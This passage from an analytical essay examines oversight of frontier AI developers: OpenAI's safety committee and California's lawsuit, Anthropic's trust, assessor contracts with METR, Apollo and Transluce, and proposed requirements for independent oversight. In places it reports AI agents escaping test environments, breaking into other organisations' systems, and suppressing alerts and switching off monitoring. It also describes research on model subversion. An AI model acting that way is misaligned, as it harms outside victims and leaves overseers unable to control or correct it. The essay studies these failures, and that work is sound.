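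Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the message board, the crashed server or earlier escapes, and it isn't public whether anyone consulted the committee before the evaluations resumed. If the responders didn't pass the news on, the committee's powers were irrelevant, because part-time directors can't halt a test they haven't heard of. If the news did reach the committee, the public would want to know whether it let the tests continue or objected without success.

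The episode also shows a gap in the committee's best-documented power. Kolter testified about delays to model releases, which come after his committee's final review, but these agents did their damage during testing, before any release. The committee's remit covers safety practices in "model development", but the unpublished contract determines whether it must approve a dangerous test or only hears about testing in general terms. The company's newer framework applies mainly to released models.

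OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the breach. That is proper for questions about the company's conduct, but the committee isn't independent on one of the open questions, which is what it knew itself. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research concentrated on the agents' behaviour.

Management afterwards tightened its controls and delayed some training in August. It said in an essay, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Executives who wanted only speed probably wouldn't have done that. It's unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision, so the pause is better evidence of the executives' intentions after a scandal than of the strength of the check on them.

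### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, alleging that they misled the public about safety and tested models they knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

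The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases, and not all of them were cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction focuses on monitoring and culture and does not mention the safety committee.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems, and Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic,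 according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But showing that a problem is widespread doesn't answer the charge that a company misdescribed its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The dispute over documents may matter more for oversight than the dispute over blame. Under the 2025 agreement, leaders of both the nonprofit and the company meet the attorney general's office regularly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and it did tell him about the 80 incidents. If his account is accurate, a state official with a signed agreement and legal power to demand documents couldn't get a full list. The committee's part-time members would probably do no better without management's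 help.

In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The staff, the advisory group, the committee and the attorney general all rely to some extent on those alerts, so a single fault can leave all of them unaware of a problem. This is the common-cause failure described earlier, but caused by software rather than by a boss who silences people.

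The money at stake is hard to estimate. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, and California also wants OpenAI to give up profits. Any penalty against the foundation would come out of a charity's funds, which makes it an odd way to punish its directors for weak supervision. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably affect the company most. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force it to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

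The company also owes the public an annual report on progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the time of the suit, but none seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. The advocacy groups want the report to cover how the committee learned of incidents and when it used its powers. That information would be more useful than another description of the committee's mandate.

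### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, sits above the board. The trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect and remove some of the directors. They were to choose a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither the chief executive nor investors decide who stays.

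This arrangement separates overseers from the people they oversee more clearly than OpenAI's overlapping boards do. A trustee who wants another term has to please the other trustees. The pool of suitable people is small, though. Christiano, one of the original trustees, left for government and later joined OpenAI's foundation.

The trust is weaker in other respects. It can't halt a release. If trustees believe a model is dangerous, they can press the directors they chose or replace them, which may take longer than the release. Those directors also have more interests to balance than OpenAI's do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law its directors weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's mission-only rule keeps its directors from considering stockholders' interests on safety questions.

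Stockholders can also change the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as those powers grew. The announcement gave no figures. The provision is sensible because such a trust was untried and a badly designed one could paralyse the company. But trustees who opposed nearly all the investors at once might lose the power they were using. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo cites, doubts that either Anthropic's or OpenAI's structure will restrain the profit motive.

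### The scaling officer and the 2026 rewrite

The Responsible Scaling Officer does much of the daily work inside Anthropic and oversees the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. Under the policy in force in 2025, he and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the trust before going ahead. Staff reported breaches of the policy to him, or to directors through a separate channel if the report concerned his own conduct.

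A co-founder is hard to intimidate and can understand the test results. But a chief science officer who approves safeguards is also judging the output of research he helps to lead. In Schuett's terms he is one of the operating staff, and his reporting line joins that of the model builders at the chief executive or lower. The policy gave the board timely information, but all of it came from two people who had already made the decision.

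In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which had pledged to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports on the company's models. Outside reviewers examine some of the reports.

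Anthropic's reasoning deserves weight, because if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, one of them may release the dangerous model anyway, with fewer precautions. OpenAI made a related complaint in its November essay, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A promise that executives don't expect to keep is also of little use, and dropping it openly is at least honest.

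The change makes the policy harder for the board to enforce, though the regular reports may improve what the board knows. Suppose a new model crosses a danger threshold and its safeguards are six weeks from completion. Under the old policy, a director had to establish that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards weren't ready. Now the director also has to know how far behind the nearest competitor is. That depends on unreleased models at other companies, and the people best placed to guess are the executives who want to continue. If they say the lead is one month and the director suspects it is six, the director has no test result to cite.

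The previous policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the rewrite should have gone through the oversight structure. A trust-appointed majority on the board would not protect against such a change if those directors found the argument about competitors convincing.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. Under the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it can publicly release a model that reaches a critical level of capability only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the safety case adequate. An earlier version named such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder. These councils can block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But their members are colleagues of the people who build the models, and Google hasn't disclosed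 how many releases the councils have refused or what they tell the directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give the company more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has a leadership team decide whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require further precautions. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" risk level and the company can't reduce the risk. The people who make that judgement work for Mark Zuckerberg, whom no other shareholder can outvote. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns named kinds of risk to "risk owners" on its staff and states that employees may take urgent concerns to government agencies. It doesn't describe a board committee with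 power over releases.

The length of a company's framework doesn't prove how careful the company is, as events at OpenAI over the summer showed. Some of these gaps may close once the board committees promised under the White House Accord begin to meet.

The table sets out what was public before then. "Undisclosed" means that the company's published policies leave the point open.

| Overseer | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who controls its information | Can it stop a release? |
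|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints, with no published protection from removal | Leadership | Safety staff report to it, and it reports to leadership | No, it recommends |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board, most of whose members are also company directors | The company must supply resources, amount undisclosed | Mostly leadership, the advisory group and Compliance, though it can demand reports | Yes, but the contract is undisclosed |
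| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Undisclosed | Management | Receives staff reports and informs the board | Yes, jointly with the chief executive under the 2025 policy |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, though a stockholder supermajority can change the trust | Undisclosed | Mostly the company | Not directly, only through directors |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Undisclosed | Management | Staff inform the councils, but what reaches Alphabet's board is undisclosed | Yes |
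| Meta: leadership team | Undisclosed, but ultimately the chief executive | Management | Research and product teams, with reviewers as needed | Yes |
| xAI: risk owners | Undisclosed | Management | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

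## Outside assessors working under contract with AI developers

Most of the overseers in that table learn about a model from the people who built it. An outside assessor can run its own tests, and the developer doesn't decide its staff's promotions. But it needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and that permission comes with conditions.

Developers have used outside assessors for some time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It gave its assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

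### The contract, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. A year later, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the terms of a six-week assessment at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Together, these documents cover most of the clauses that affect an assessor's independence.

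The developer chooses the assessor. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because companies worry that visiting assessors could carry secrets to rivals, as CNA reported. But a developer could use the same power to favour people who were easy to deal with last time, and it could do so without rejecting anyone, by not inviting the others.

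Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it). Even if Transluce finds the tests excellent, the public would learn nothing new about whether OpenAI can keep its agents inside a test environment, which it failed to do in July. A developer can get an honest and favourable report by inviting assessors to examine whatever it does best, although the subject of Transluce's review is not an easy one for OpenAI.

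Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, records of earlier training and test runs, and written arguments that the models are safe. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI.

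*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A developer that sees an assessor's test questions in advance could train its model to pass. An assessor who works on the developer's computers may find it harder to keep those questions hidden.

Contact with staff matters because employees know things that never appear in documents. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's agents went rogue. Executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An assessor who talked informally with either employee might have heard about their concerns well before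 July.

Assessors are less likely to meet someone who knows about a problem if the developer picks which employees they may talk to. If four of the 200 people who worked on a training run know about a problem, and assessors may talk to ten of the 200 chosen at random, there's about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten knows. With 50 people, the chance rises to about 69%. Real lists aren't random, since a helpful developer would include the best-informed people and a defensive one would leave them out.

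Rules on redaction and publication determine what everyone else learns. Under the 2025 excerpts, testers needed OpenAI's written approval for anything they wanted to publish. Their results from unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and so did the terms of the contract. If OpenAI refused approval, a tester bound by all of these clauses couldn't publish the finding or explain the rule that prevented it. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers did publish, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on o1. But the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI could refuse.

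Other developers have had a similar power. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could go into the public report.

The 2025 restriction on unreleased models usually mattered less once a model came out, but it stayed in place if the company cancelled the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. Transluce's agreement similarly bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if a model is too dangerous to sell, the public may never read the assessment of it, even if the company's staff keep using the model.

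The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This may be the most useful clause in the agreement, because the committee otherwise depends heavily on management for information.

Transluce's six-week assessment begins in early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader one in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report while negotiating for better access. Like METR, it takes no payment but depends on continued access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, described what she hears from assessors: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

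### Two visits in the summer of 2026

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each embedded one researcher at OpenAI in a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the premises.

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents, CNA reported. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but neither group had verified the fixes.

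OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the visit ended. The summary covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose those redactions.

A short summary was defensible because a detailed account of a security system's weaknesses can help an attacker. The rule against disclosing redactions is harder to defend. An attacker learns very little from a note that OpenAI has removed two paragraphs, but without the note a reader can't tell whether the summary leaves out a few technical details or the main finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

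METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was a separate job under different conditions. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators had only two days on site at first, but OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators spent six days on site, which gave them at most 18 working days between them. There was far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI controlled the time available as well as the redactions, and the shortage of time may have limited what the investigation could establish as much as any redaction did.

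### The September pledges

The breach increased the pressure on developers to let outsiders see more. In September Anthropic pledged to embed independent assessors with the same access as employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that assessors such as METR could verify that the company kept its safety commitments and judge how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match the pledge, and spoke of "employee-like access".

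Neither phrase has an agreed meaning. METR offered one in October, proposing that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That is a high standard, because an employee pursuing a lead can usually look at another team's files without a contract amendment.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It presented the agreements as support for its promises under the White House Accord.

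METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward.) Within the limits of that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

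Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is a sign of independence, but a company also has a reason to stay on good terms with a buyer willing to pay that much.

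### Apollo's terms

In one of the larger engagements, six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

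OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish it if it found one. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

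This rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and an offhand remark shouldn't become a public accusation without a check. But asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. If only eight people are on the approved list and two of them work on monitoring, OpenAI can quickly guess who it was.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is probably weaker than it sounds, because nearly every finding about an unreleased model involves something confidential, and a company could usually cite confidentiality when asking to remove a finding it disliked.

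Apollo's right to explain what OpenAI withheld, and how that affects Apollo's conclusions, seems more valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone judging OpenAI's motives. Readers will see that a conclusion rests on evidence they can't inspect, and can decide how much to trust it.

The table compares these terms with Transluce's and with those of the summer pilot.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo Research | Transluce |
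|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Public result | A broad summary | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Can OpenAI redact? | Yes | Yes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, if the information isn't public |
| Can the assessor say so? | No | Yes | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

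The last row has changed the most since the summer. It also differs clearly from the 2025 excerpts, under which the contract terms themselves were confidential.

### The argument over access

Critics mostly compared the agreements with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

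Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and gave each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it isn't neutral, but the published terms support most of the complaint. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

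Some limits on assessors' access make sense for a first attempt. An employee who leaks secrets risks their career at the company, while an assessor may visit a competitor next month. Slack also contains many personal conversations and unrelated business. OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels relevant to their question, which would still give them substantial access, though much less than an employee has.

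Mowshowitz's position is the most persuasive. He welcomes the agreements and considers OpenAI's chosen partners credible, but says the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the pledge. The arrangement would be less objectionable if OpenAI had called it a six-week or four-month trial on the way to employee-like access. Transluce's planned follow-up suggests that OpenAI may yet treat it that way.

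### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic made its pledge first. It has since announced embedded assessors from Accenture's Faculty business, and METR has assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR published that assessment on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was using AI to develop models significantly faster. The assessment worried people in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and NPR reported that some of them called for new regulation. The assessment counts in favour of the arrangement, because a developer that wanted only flattering assessments would hardly have welcomed it.

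But METR's revealing report answered one particular question about research, which isn't the same as having standing access. The September pledge was about checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments in general. Faculty's staff are better placed to do that from day to day, but they have commercial conflicts because of Accenture's other dealings with the company. As of November, Anthropic had therefore shown more willingness to let in a critical outsider than to give one broad, ongoing access.

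### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, whom press reports named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which Balesni had also been involved. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, the documents that set out why a model is safe enough.

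OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later the company said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

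The researchers gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also gave a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak had to talk closely with METR to do his job, and tried to follow company policies that were still being written as the investigation went on. He said elsewhere that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
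- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the company to end her access. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

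Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly right, because a company can have a confidentiality rule that its employees honestly believe doesn't cover their work. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and it may be unable to give details without revealing some of them. But it has offered the public no evidence that would help rule out retaliation.

Both sides agree that dealings with an outside evaluator were part of the dispute. An engineer who hears this, and doesn't know exactly what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong, may decide to tell the next assessor as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They aren't neutral witnesses and nobody has surveyed the staff, but it would be odd if the dismissals had no effect. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers for a living, concludes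 more broadly in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of letting them do so.

Engineers on Apollo's list of approved staff know that the company wants them to talk to the assessors, which may be reassuring after October. But the list also implies that engineers who aren't on it should keep away from the assessors.

Whistleblower protections are of limited help to employees who talk to outside assessors. OpenAI recognises a right to go to a government agency, but that right doesn't obviously extend to disclosures to METR or Apollo, so an engineer who confides in one of them probably has a weaker claim to protection than one who goes to an agency. OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort by publishing what employees may tell an assessor without asking first. The three researchers asked for something similar in their letter.

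### Rules that could change the bargain

An assessor negotiating alone has little leverage, because a developer that dislikes its terms can hire another one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Shared standards make this kind of shopping harder by giving every assessor the same minimum terms to insist on.

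AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, is an attempt at such a standard. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent assessments, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. Nobody enforces it, so an assessor that can't get the conditions can report the shortfall or walk away, but walking away only works if the next assessor does the same. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and assessors went further, calling for assessors to have full editorial control and for companies to give several assessment groups the same access as their own safety staff.

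California has gone beyond voluntary standards with two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ assessors, and AB 1405 creates a registry of them. An early version of SB 813 had the state's attorney general designate these organizations and let him revoke the designation of any that lost its independence from the AI industry. Lawmakers rewrote the bill before passing it, so the final arrangements may differ. The 2025 version of AB 1405 put the Government Operations Agency in charge of the registry and had it collect reports of misconduct by auditors.

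Even with a standard and a registry, a developer can choose its own assessor. They could still influence its choice, because a developer that hires an unregistered firm, or one with a file of complaints, will have to explain why.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November with recommendations on two questions that matter more for the contracts at OpenAI: whether California should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded assessors, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A legal duty to accept assessors would weaken the renewal clause in particular, since a developer could replace an awkward assessor but couldn't go without one.

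Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Jefferson Public Radio also reports Bauer-Kahan's opposite worry, that voluntary testing can become a performance to reassure the public. Both concerns are plausible. A company that wants to learn something will benefit most from a voluntary assessment, but such a company also has the least need for a legal requirement.

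Illinois will test compulsory audits when SB 315 begins requiring them in 2028. The state's attorney general will most likely enforce the requirement, as attorneys general do under California's and New York's main laws on advanced AI. How independent the audits are will depend on who selects the auditor and who sees the full report, as it did at Enron.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the strongest enforcer, the European Commission, which supervises it through its AI Office and can fine developers. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, as well as doing their own testing. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. They must also give outside evaluators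 free access for further testing after release.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its riskiest models but doesn't require outside evaluators, so a company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance in some other way. The code also lets the developer choose the evaluator. A developer whose terms put off every serious assessor could claim that it had found nobody qualified, and the Commission would then have to ask what terms it had offered.

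## What independent oversight of AI developers would require

An assessor, safety team or board committee can do little if the developer dictates its terms. The people under review must not control the overseer's job, funding or access to information, and someone must be able to act on what the overseer finds. The table breaks this into seven requirements. Its time periods are illustrative, and no AI developer has publicly adopted all seven.

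| Requirement | Failure it makes harder | A concrete form |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal outside management's control | An overseer softens a finding to keep a job | Directors who aren't executives appoint the head of safety for a single five-year term, with removal only for cause |
| Funding that management can't cut | A budget shrinks after an unwelcome report | A separate account holds three years' money |
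| Access without prior permission | Management steers the overseer away from a problem | The overseer can open any relevant record and talk to any employee |
| Findings that go to two places | One person buries a report | The board and a regulator get the full report on the same day |
| Power to delay a release or demand an answer | The board hears a warning and ignores it | The overseer can impose a 14-day hold, which the directors can lift only by publishing reasons |
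| Outside review of redactions | A company hides an embarrassing finding as a trade secret | An arbitrator reads the full report and decides within ten days |
| A check on the overseer | The overseer is careless, timid or captured | A second team repeats a sample of its work |

### Jobs and money

An outsider, such as an arbitrator or a court, would have to judge whether an overseer's dismissal had good cause. The overseer's pay also needs to follow a formula, since Boeing kept control of pay after Congress had reformed the rest of the arrangement. At a company whose chief executive controls the votes, requiring the directors' consent to a dismissal adds little protection because he can replace them, so an outside body would also have to agree.

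These protections also shield bad overseers. Allowing dismissal for neglect deals with the worst cases, and the fixed term limits how long the others can stay. Neither measure helps much against someone who does a mediocre job for five years, which is a drawback of independence.

Caputo suggests funding oversight from a separate pot that doesn't depend on the company's continued growth. Suppose a safety team costs $40 million a year and the pot starts with $120 million, which the company tops up every January. If management refuses a top-up after a harsh report, the team still has two years' money. But a fixed sum buys less as models grow. If the cost of testing a new model rises by 50% a year, $40 million in the third year buys only as much testing as about $18 million did in the first. The company could tie the budget to its spending on training, with a minimum so that the team still has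 enough money in a bad year.

### Access without asking first

Developers object that outsiders with unrestricted access could steal from them, and the danger is real. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. The paper proposes that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored company devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks.

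An auditor rarely needs a copy of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the auditor can question the model on the company's machines. Engineers are also developing sealed computing environments where the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't see the auditor's questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

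Such measures could protect weights fairly well. Ideas are harder to protect, because an assessor can't unlearn a training method. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers and assessors discussed two safeguards in October 2026. One would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable, and the restriction could continue for some months after the placement ends. The other would have company employees watch the assessors work. That would defeat much of the purpose of interviews, since few engineers will criticise their boss while a colleague listens. A log of the files each assessor opened would deter theft without this drawback, provided managers can't read it unless there are signs of a leak.

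Employees may also tell an independent overseer less, much as Adams and Ferreira expect chief executives to tell strict boards less. A developer can limit this loss of information by keeping an ordinary safety team that works closely with researchers and adding a separate auditor, instead of turning the team into one. If a developer withholds documents without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against the company. For example, the auditor could tell readers not to rely on a monitor if the developer won't produce its logs. This doesn't work for a remark that an engineer decides not to make over lunch, and there is no adequate reply to that part of the objection.

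### Reports and redactions

Brundage and colleagues propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Before the report was final, the company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections. The board could see from this record whether managers had corrected a mistake or talked the auditor out of a finding.

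Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded assessors could publish. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to be able to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. New firms are the least able to resist pressure from a famous client.

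Redaction is difficult even when everyone is honest, because one fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. Suppose a monitor checks only one in fifty of an AI agent's actions, and a report includes that number. An attacker could use it, but the public has a good reason to know that most of the agent's actions go unchecked. A third party who had read the full report could replace the number with "a small fraction". Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for such disputes until a standard-setting body can take them over. The arbitrator would need technical knowledge and permission to see secrets, and shouldn't be appointed by the developer.

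### The power to delay

An overseer with a veto can stop a release, but it is then making a business decision that nobody elected or hired it to make. A duty to reply is milder, and Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to respond publicly to an oversight body's recommendations as well as its binding decisions. A short hold on a release falls between the two, because the directors still decide but have to do so openly. The hold should also cover dangerous internal tests, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release.

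One objection to independent oversight is that it could delay a company's releases while competitors go ahead. Schuett accepts that an internal audit function might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. He replies that rushing is expensive too, and cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, worth $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A one-day fall in one company's share price is weak evidence that careful companies do better.

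As a rough calculation, suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. A 14-day hold on its release would then cost the company at most $140 million, and three holds in a year would cost at most $420 million. The company would break even if the holds lowered its yearly chance of an $8.4 billion loss by five percentage points. The case for holds is stronger from the public's point of view, because people outside the company would suffer part of the damage from an accident but lose less from the delay.

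If every developer faces the same hold, none falls behind the others. This is the best reply to the objection that holds put a developer at a disadvantage, but it doesn't apply when a rival is in a country without the rule. A developer with such a rival can keep its holds short and use them only for serious findings, but it will still lose some time, and no reform inside one company or country can fully prevent that.

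### Who checks the overseer

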